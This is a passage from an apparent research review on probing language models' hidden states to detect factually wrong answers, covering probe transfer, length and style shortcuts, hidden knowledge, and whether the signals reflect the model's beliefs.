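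The alterations were typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French or Spanish. Across ten models, separation generally got worse as the altered text became less probable to the language model. With Llama 3.1 8B, linear and non-linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, and the AUROCs of both declined. Separation declined faster when the model was asked directly whether each statement was true. Translation also reduced separation, although it hardly changed how probable the text was.

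Negation was the exception, as non-linear probes retrained on negated statements did about as well as on the originals. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that those failures came from the trained probe and not from the hidden states, which fits Poulis and colleagues' result in the middle layers.

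They interpret the other declines as a sign that how models store knowledge depends on superficial wording. However, a typo in "Denver" or in an atomic number can remove part of the fact being tested, which no detector could then reliably recover. They also didn't test natural paraphrases, which are hard to produce automatically in large numbers without changing the meaning. The study is therefore better evidence about damaged or unusual text than about ordinary rewording.

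Contrastive training could treat a statement and its misspelled copy as a positive pair. This could teach the encoder to ignore spelling differences that leave the truth signal intact, but the training can't restore information that the language model's hidden states have lost.

### Labels that an answer alone cannot predict

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging transfer results in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They changed the labels so that a probe couldn't succeed using only an answer's length or style.

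They had a model answer a question and then added the word "True" or "False" after the answer. The probe reads the hidden state at the added word and predicts whether this word agrees with the facts. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the four classes are:

| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | Agrees |
| Canberra | False | Disagrees |
| Sydney | True | Disagrees |
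| Sydney | False | Agrees |

Each test answer appears once with the word "True" added and once with "False", so both labels have the same answers, with the same lengths, styles and topics. Any score calculated from the question and answer alone therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. So does any score calculated from the added word alone, because "True" and "False" are equally common under both labels.

Bhandari and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each of 20,000 training questions from TriviaQA, they sampled 32 answers, removed duplicates, and labelled the rest by approximately matching them to a reference answer. The training sets contained 643,000 to 1.2 million examples. The main probe was a network with three hidden layers, trained with cross-entropy.

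They chose the layer on separate TriviaQA questions and then tested the probe, without retraining it, on questions from HaluEval and PopQA, a dataset about obscure people and things. The models wrote all the answers, which avoids the cues that *PARALLAX* and Marín had pointed out in HaluEval's supplied answers.

For comparison, they trained ordinary binary probes to predict from the last token of the answer whether it was correct. The table gives the AUROCs.

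| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Four classes | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Binary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Four classes | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Binary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Four classes | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Binary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six transfer tests and scored 0.05 higher on average across all six. With Gemma and Llama, the binary probes were better on TriviaQA but worse on both new datasets, as one would expect if they relied partly on cues specific to TriviaQA.

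But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. The added word may have led the model to compare the answer with what it had learned, much as the question did in the experiments of Poulis and colleagues. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of the labels would require training a binary probe at the added word. Several test sets also contained different numbers of answers for the two probes, so the comparisons weren't always on the same answers. Qwen's binary probe was weak even on TriviaQA, which makes it an easy baseline.

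When applied to the last token of the answer, without an added word, the four-class network had an AUROC of 0.70 for Gemma, but its results for Llama and Qwen were not distinguishable from guessing.

On PopQA, Qwen asked which of several people or things the question meant in 16% of its responses, and Llama did so in 22%. The matching rule counted these requests as wrong answers. They were rare in TriviaQA, so the probes had little chance to learn to classify them as wrong.

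### A shortcut through the added word

The four classes don't rule out a cue that combines the answer with the added word. Suppose 70% of wrong answers are long and 70% of correct answers are short. A probe could predict agreement for a short answer followed by "True" and for a long answer followed by "False", and disagreement otherwise. It would be right 70% of the time by detecting only length and the added word. Bhandari and colleagues mention this kind of shortcut as an open problem.

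The non-linear network's AUROC on TriviaQA was higher than the best linear probe's by 0.05 for Gemma, 0.08 for Llama and 0.10 for Qwen. The best linear probe was a linear discriminant analysis. The training sets were large enough to estimate its covariance matrix well, and shrinkage changed its AUROC by at most 0.01. The non-linear network was also better in five of the six transfer tests. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the network reached 0.57 and the mean-difference direction 0.67.

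This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that a linear probe is enough, but the four-class task is harder for a linear probe by design. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let $t$ be 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The added word agrees with the facts when $ct=1$. Suppose the hidden state is a simple sum:

$$h=cv+ts+e$$

Here $v$ is the direction for correctness, $s$ is the direction for the added word, and $e$ covers everything else about the answer. The examples labelled "agrees" are correct answers with "True", at $v+s$, and wrong answers with "False", at $-v-s$. The examples labelled "disagrees" are at $v-s$ and $-v+s$. Apart from $e$, each class averages to zero. Since $e$ is the same for both copies of an answer, the two class averages are equal and a linear probe can't learn anything, even though correctness lies along a single direction. A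 non-linear network can extract $c$ and $t$ separately and multiply them.

The linear probes scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on TriviaQA, so the hidden states must already contain some combination of the answer and the added word. The network may get its advantage over the probes by computing more of this combination itself, using either correctness or a cue such as length. That advantage is therefore weak evidence that correctness requires a curved boundary under ordinary labels.

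Bhandari and colleagues kept only the 64 main directions of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional hidden states and retrained their probe. It retained 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it still retained more than 70% on TriviaQA and HaluEval but no longer worked on PopQA. They chose the directions by size rather than by usefulness for detecting truth, so a trained encoder with a short output might do better. Still, the result is a reason to choose an encoder's output size using data from more than one source.

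### Balanced contrastive pairs

Bhandari and colleagues didn't use a contrastive loss, but judging from their design, the same balancing could be built into one. This method hasn't been tested.

Each answer would enter the batch twice, once with "True" and once with "False". Two examples would form a positive pair if they share an agreement label and a negative pair otherwise. For "Canberra, True", the positives would include correct answers with "True" and wrong answers with "False". The negatives would include "Canberra, False", which differs from the anchor in only one word.

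In the length example above, half of this anchor's positives are correct answers, 30% of which are long, and half are wrong answers, 70% of which are long. Half of the positives are therefore long. By the same calculation, half of the negatives are also long, so length alone doesn't distinguish the two groups. This works only if the loss uses two labels. If it treated the four classes as separate clusters, length would again help to separate correct answers with "True" from wrong answers with "True".

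To score a new answer, one would encode both copies and compare their distances to $\mu$, the average vector for examples that agree:

$$\text{suspicion}=D(z_{\text{True}},\mu)-D(z_{\text{False}},\mu)$$

If the answer is correct, the "True" copy should be closer to $\mu$, which makes the score negative; if it is wrong, the "False" copy should be closer.

A non-linear encoder could still combine length with the added word. Choosing correct and wrong answers of similar length for each question would remove that cue, and one could check the matching with a classifier given only the length and the added word. Other cues, such as cautious phrasing, would need the same treatment. Measuring the effect of the balancing would also require training a second encoder on ordinary truth labels at the same added word and testing both encoders on the same new datasets.

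## Tests of whether the separation reflects what the model knows

If an encoder separates true answers from false ones on new datasets, and length, style and topic can't explain its success, one could make any of four claims about the language model. Each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The hidden states contain information that predicts whether an answer is correct | Better predictions on new questions than the text and the model's output allow |
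| The model has information that an outside reader lacks | Better predictions than the same method gets from another model's hidden states |
| The model uses this information when it answers | Changing only this information changes the answer in the expected way |
| The model believes that its answer is false | A degree of confidence that fits the model's other answers and affects what it writes |

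Suppose a model writes that a little-known novelist was born in Leeds, but she was actually born in York. An encoder could correctly flag the answer because rare names may produce distinctive hidden states, and models are usually wrong about people with rare names. This would support only the first claim. Another model could also detect that the name is rare. The signal may not affect what the original model writes, and that model may contain no information that favours York over Leeds.

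### What the hidden states add

It can be hard to show that a probe on hidden states predicts correctness better than features of the prompt do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares such a probe with predictions from prompt features such as question category. Category is a strong baseline because the rate of correct answers ranged from 20% in one category to 62% in another. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline overall, but 2.5 points worse within the category of obscure questions. Both differences are within the variation between test folds.

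The paper contrasts whether an answer is correct with whether the model refuses to answer or makes something up. The model's own computation determines which of these it does, so its late hidden states must contain that outcome. Correctness depends on whether the answer matches the world, and the model can produce an answer without representing whether it is correct.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports small but reliable gains from adding hidden states to signals from the output. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base, it rose by only 0.0016 and 0.0040, respectively. Hidden states alone scored higher on the identifier task, but so did the other signals, and knowing which identifier it was gave an AUROC of 0.98 with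 Qwen. Measuring an encoder's contribution therefore requires comparing a detector that uses only the simple signals with one that also uses the encoder, because the encoder's own AUROC doesn't show how much it adds.

### Answers that rank first but never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models have factual knowledge that doesn't reach their output. They define knowledge through ranking. For a question with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones, and any score $s$ calculated from the model, knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

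$$K=\frac{1}{|A||W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\left[s(a)>s(w)\right]$$

$K$ is the AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. An external score may use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every external score.

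For example, one question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, because the model gave "BMW" a high probability. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the model to verify each answer, and the probability of "True" ranked five pairs correctly. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

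The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had a language model label the results. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model answered correctly, using its correct answer and a wrong one. No person or company appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning facts about them.

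The probe's average $K$ was higher than the best external score's by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% on average. These are relative gaps, so an increase from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. Chance can't easily explain this, since a random ranking would put the correct answer first only about 1% of the time if a question had 100 distinct wrong answers. This knowledge is hard to use, though. Choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the samples whenever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%.

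The evidence that this knowledge is hidden is weaker than the evidence that the probe works. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. The probe had also learned from labelled answers, while the external scores had no training. Asking the model to verify answers was the best external method in every setting, and it is the reason the gap between the probe and the external scores is small for Llama. A better prompt might therefore narrow the gap for the other models too.

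*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap with numbers. Linear models trained on a language model's hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than its written answers did. A few dozen labelled examples were enough to train them, and a transfer method worked without any labels for the statistic being estimated.

A contrastive encoder could train on the same pairs as Gekhman and colleagues' probe. It might then use something the model has learned about the bus to separate "BMW" from "Volvo Buses". If the model has learned nothing about the bus, the encoder can use only general cues, such as which kinds of company name were usually correct in training.

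### The choice of baseline

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion much like that of Gekhman and colleagues. They used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions, so all the answers were supplied. They calculated a mean-difference direction from only 50 questions, then chose whichever option lay farthest along it.

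With Qwen2.5-7B, this gave 80% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 48% for the output baseline. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B rose from 29% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues inferred that the models contained more information about correctness than their outputs reflected.

That inference depends on the baseline, which measured how probable each option's words were after the question, adjusted for length. A correct option can score lower than a wrong one because it uses an unusual word. Gekhman and colleagues found that asking the model to verify an answer always revealed more knowledge than measuring such probabilities did.

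Another way to ask is to show the model all the options, labeled with letters, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the letters. This lets the model compare the options with one another. A gap between a probe's results and those from one way of asking can't establish that the knowledge is hidden.

TruthfulQA showed the largest gains, but it is probably a poor dataset for testing hidden knowledge. With the three smallest models, a direction learned from ARC-Challenge improved on the TruthfulQA baseline by 5 to 13 percentage points, while one learned from 50 TruthfulQA questions improved on it by 38 to 45. Most of the gain thus came from labels specific to TruthfulQA, and Marín pointed out that the true answers in that dataset are longer and more cautious. The ARC-Challenge direction did not help select among a model's own answers. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose one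 of five answers to each trivia question, accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.3%, although a perfect choice would have given 46.7%.

A direction can be consistent across examples without tracking correctness. Armstrong and colleagues calculated a second direction, from the question with no answer to the question with its correct answer. It was much more consistent across examples than the direction between wrong and correct answers. But when used to choose answers to science questions with Gemma 2 2B, it was right only 28% of the time, compared with 67% for the other direction, because it mainly reflected the presence of an answer. An encoder trained to pull correct answers together and push them away from questions without answers could likewise produce very tight clusters while learning almost nothing about correctness.

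### Reading the question through another model

Even if a probe beats every way of asking the model, another model that reads the same text might supply the same information. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B would answer a question correctly. One linear probe used Qwen's own hidden states at the end of the question. Other probes used the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for comparison. All the probes learned from the same labels, which recorded whether Qwen answered each question correctly. The paper then repeated the test with Llama and Gemma as the models to predict.

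On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage over those of outside models. In an extended comparison that included Qwen3-32B, the difference in layer-averaged AUROC from the best outside model was between −0.014 and +0.021 on three factual datasets. Only Gemma had a clear advantage, but its hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they may simply represent questions better.

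This doesn't rule out private information, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Llama's hidden states can predict Qwen's success fairly well by predicting Llama's. To remove this advantage, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

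On these disputed factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states did better. At the best layer, their advantage in AUROC was 0.03 to 0.08 for the three smaller models. Ashuach and colleagues also report each advantage as a share of the distance to a perfect score. Together, the two figures imply that the probes on a model's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.59. By this measure, the models do have private information, but a detector that relied on it alone would be of little use.

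Some of the advantage may also arise because disputed questions mislead the probe on the outside model. On these questions, Llama is right exactly when Qwen is wrong. The probe on Llama's hidden states has learned to treat signs that Llama is right as signs that Qwen is right, but here they indicate the opposite. This can happen only if Llama's hidden states contain information specific to Llama, so the result still supports the existence of private information, but it doesn't measure how much Qwen's hidden states add.

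The advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared around layers 10 to 15, where models seem to retrieve stored facts. In mathematics there was no advantage at any layer. On disputed questions from GSM1K, a set of school math problems, the best outside model did better by 0.09 to 0.15, though each pair of models had only about 140 to 220 such questions. A likely reason is that a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while knowledge of a particular fact depends on what each model learned.

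These probes read only the question. An outside model may do even better with complete answers, since it can apply its own knowledge to them. The linear probes in *Grounding Probes* did well on RAGTruth using a model that hadn't written the answers. In RAGTruth, the source text contains the facts, so the model that wrote the answer has no obvious advantage over another model given the same text. Ashuach and colleagues also cite work by Xiao and colleagues in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes specific to one model.

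An encoder that separates a model's true and false answers needs the same comparison. The test is to have a second model read the same questions and answers, train an identical encoder on its hidden states, and check whether that encoder separates true from false answers just as cleanly. The large text verifier that matched or beat HSRM comes close to this comparison, and its success is consistent with the absence of private information in mathematics.

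### Familiar associations look like facts

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's hidden states mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. A model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training text. It might answer "Portland" when asked the same about Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned little. Both answers are false, but only the first comes from a strong association with the person.

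To sort false answers into these two kinds, Cheang and colleagues prevented later tokens from using information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then trained separate detectors for each kind of error. The table gives the AUROCs.

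| Detector's input | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden states of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Popularity, measured by monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, was enough on its own to detect most unassociated errors, so a detector can score 0.87 by recognising obscure subjects. The hidden states did somewhat better, at 0.93, but that is not enough to conclude that they represent whether an answer is true.

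The selection rule exaggerates the contrast a little. It picks errors that depend on the subject at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does, so the two groups are somewhat similar by definition. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the flow of attention, but they found the same similarity when they disturbed the hidden states directly. An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, so the hidden states carry some information about associated errors, though much less than about other errors.

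A single overall score can hide this weakness. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a detector that scored 0.93 on these and 0.69 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of about 0.89. The weakness matters more for familiar topics. Among the most popular subjects, associated errors made up 14% of all answers and unassociated errors 34%, so almost three in ten errors were associated. Among the least popular subjects, about one in a hundred errors was associated.

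Cheang and colleagues also measured how similar the hidden states were within each group. By layer 25 of Llama, pairs of unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for pairs of correct answers and pairs of associated errors. The model adds a lot of information about familiar subjects, which moves their hidden states apart, while the hidden states for unfamiliar subjects stay close to a common pattern.

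Unassociated errors are already fairly close together, so a contrastive encoder could easily cluster them. Associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. The encoder could still separate them perfectly in training, because 2,000 training answers are few enough to fit any labels in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Only separate scores for each kind of error on new questions would show whether the separation holds beyond the training answers.

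### Whether the model uses the signal

The third claim requires an intervention. TruthX's edits are one, but they don't show that the model normally relies on the edited direction.

Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of the unassociated cases, 28% of the associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it couldn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones. The result for unassociated errors shows that a model can learn to act on a signal in its hidden states. It also suggests that the original model didn't fully use the signal, since it had answered these questions.

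Ruscio and Thompson (2026) offer an explanation for this in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*. They report that models reliably distinguish uncertain inputs from factual ones, but that the signal moves into directions of the hidden state that have little effect on the output. They also found that uncertain inputs spread over two to three times as many independent directions as factual ones, and split into separate groups instead of converging on a single state of abstention.

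If they are right, an encoder could detect a signal that the model does not use. The separation would then be good evidence for the first claim and evidence against the third. The loss would also produce the single cluster of false answers in a contrastive plot, because it pulls together scattered groups that have the same label.

### Verdicts that don't depend on the question

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, investigated where a probe's signal comes from. They blocked all later tokens from attending to the essential words in a question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?", and checked whether the probe's verdict on the model's answer changed. They called a case question-anchored if the verdict changed and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. They repeated this with 12 models and four sets of questions.

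This rule would produce two groups even if there were only one mechanism, because some verdicts lie near the cut-off and change easily. But Luo and colleagues had other evidence of two mechanisms. When they measured how strongly a probe's loss depended on attention to the question, the values formed two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. When they ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's output hardly changed for answer-anchored cases but changed a lot for the others.

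Question-anchored cases involved better-known subjects, and the models answered them correctly more often. For obscure subjects, the verdict depended mainly on the answer itself. This fits the results of Cheang and colleagues, since a model can connect a question to its answer only if it has learned something about the subject.

An answer-anchored verdict, one that a probe also gives without the question, is poor evidence of knowledge. "Columbia" is the right capital for South Carolina but the wrong one for Ohio, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether it is correct. Unless the answer's text contains evidence, as when a longer answer restates the question or contradicts itself, the probe must be using something like how often answers of that form were wrong in training.

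Luo and colleagues improved detection by treating the two groups differently. One method combines two specialised probes, and another adjusts the attention from answer to question before the probe reads the hidden state. On Llama 3 8B, adjusting the attention raised the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.940 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.791 on questions from Google searches. A classifier could also predict a case's group from unaltered hidden states, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 across three models. Luo and colleagues call this self-awareness, but a classifier that recognises familiar subjects might do equally well.

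Contrastive training with two labels, true and false, pulls false answers together whether they conflict with what the model learned, for example about South Carolina, or merely look unreliable. One could run the encoder on hidden states from the answer alone, without the question, and measure how far each point moves. If a false answer stays in its cluster, the encoder placed it there using cues in the answer.

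### True, false and neither

A model may not believe that a false answer is false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but the model may never have learned where Bissau is. In that case, a probe trained with the label "false" learns what the researcher knows, not what the model knows. They argue for three categories based on the model's knowledge: true if that knowledge supports the statement, false if it supports the opposite, and neither if it doesn't support either one enough.

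They also cite Herrmann and Levinstein, the philosophers who had found that truth probes failed on negated statements. The two argue that a probe should provide values that can be interpreted as uncertainty, not only labels. Belief comes in degrees, but a hidden state's distance from a boundary isn't a degree of belief. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't read that part of the hidden state.

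Contrastive encoders make this problem easy to see. Take prototypes at opposite ends of the unit sphere, and an answer whose cosine with the "true" prototype is 0.2. The formula for two prototypes gives

$$p(\text{true})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.2-(-0.2)}{\tau}\right)$$

which is 0.60 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at 0.1. The language model and the answer's position are the same in both cases. Only the researcher's setting differs, so neither number can be the model's degree of belief. One could adjust the temperature until answers with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The number would then be a good forecast of accuracy, but it would still describe how often such answers match the labels.

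Belief also has to be coherent. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should not also believe that Paris is not in France. The failures on negated statements show that many probes don't meet this condition. The middle-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did much better, so the condition can be met, at least for simple statements. A belief should also influence behaviour, which relates to the third claim.

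Claims that a model is lying need even more evidence. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* considers a model that answers 70% of questions correctly while a probe on its hidden states gets 75%. Both could be right on 60% of the questions, the model alone on another 10%, and the probe alone on another 15%. The probe would then have corrected some of the model's errors and introduced others, as usually happens with two imperfect predictors, so the gap in accuracy does not show that the model hides the truth in 5% of cases.

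To test for the third category, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their detector, sAwMIL, examines every token and has separate linear classifiers for true, false and neither. It can return more than one label when the classification is uncertain. Across 16 open models, they found that the signals for true and false statements were not symmetrical, and that the "neither" statements produced a third kind of signal. Common probes didn't find a reliable direction that transferred, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

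The third signal may partly reflect strange names. "Staakess" is an unusual string of letters, and a model could detect this without assessing whether it has enough support for the statement. Real but obscure places would be a harder test.

One test would be to train the encoder on true and false statements only and then give it the "neither" statements. If they landed between the two clusters, the encoder would at least have learned something compatible with uncertainty, whereas if they landed among the false statements, its "false" cluster would include answers about which the model has no information. This test would be more informative than adding a third label to the contrastive loss, because with equally large classes the optimum of that loss is three tight clusters, 120 degrees apart, whatever the labels mean.

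### How predicting text could produce a truth signal

It isn't obvious why learning to predict text would lead language models to represent truth. One possible reason is that true statements tend to occur together. Careful sources make fewer mistakes than careless ones, so whether one sentence is true helps to predict the next.

Suppose half of all texts come from careful sources, whose statements are true 90% of the time, and half from careless ones, whose statements are true 50% of the time. A text begins with a statement about chemistry and continues with one about geography. If the first statement is true, the probability that the source is careful is

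$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5}\approx0.64$$

and the probability that the second statement is true is $0.64\times0.9+0.36\times0.5$, or about 0.76. If the first statement is false, the same calculation gives about 0.17 for a careful source and 0.57 for a true second statement.

A model that has learned both facts can therefore predict the geography better if it keeps track of whether the chemistry was right. The same signal is useful for any pair of topics, so training might produce one direction that many topics share. This would explain why a probe trained on arithmetic can work on statements about cities. It would also mean that the model uses the signal to predict what kind of text follows rather than to avoid its own errors.

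Such a signal would be absent for false statements about facts the model hasn't learned, in chemistry for example. It would reflect agreement with the associations the model has learned, so a popular myth that otherwise careful sources repeat would count as true. The direction might also partly represent style, if the model distinguishes careless sources by their spelling or tone.

If the model has learned the atomic number of hydrogen, an encoder could use this kind of signal to separate "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" from the correct statement, but it could not use the signal to reject a myth that the model has learned as fact. If the myth is labelled false, the encoder can still lower its loss by memorising the example or by using another cue, such as the cautious wording of the corrections. One could test which of these happened by writing new myths and corrections in the same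 style, on topics absent from training, and checking whether they still form separate clusters.
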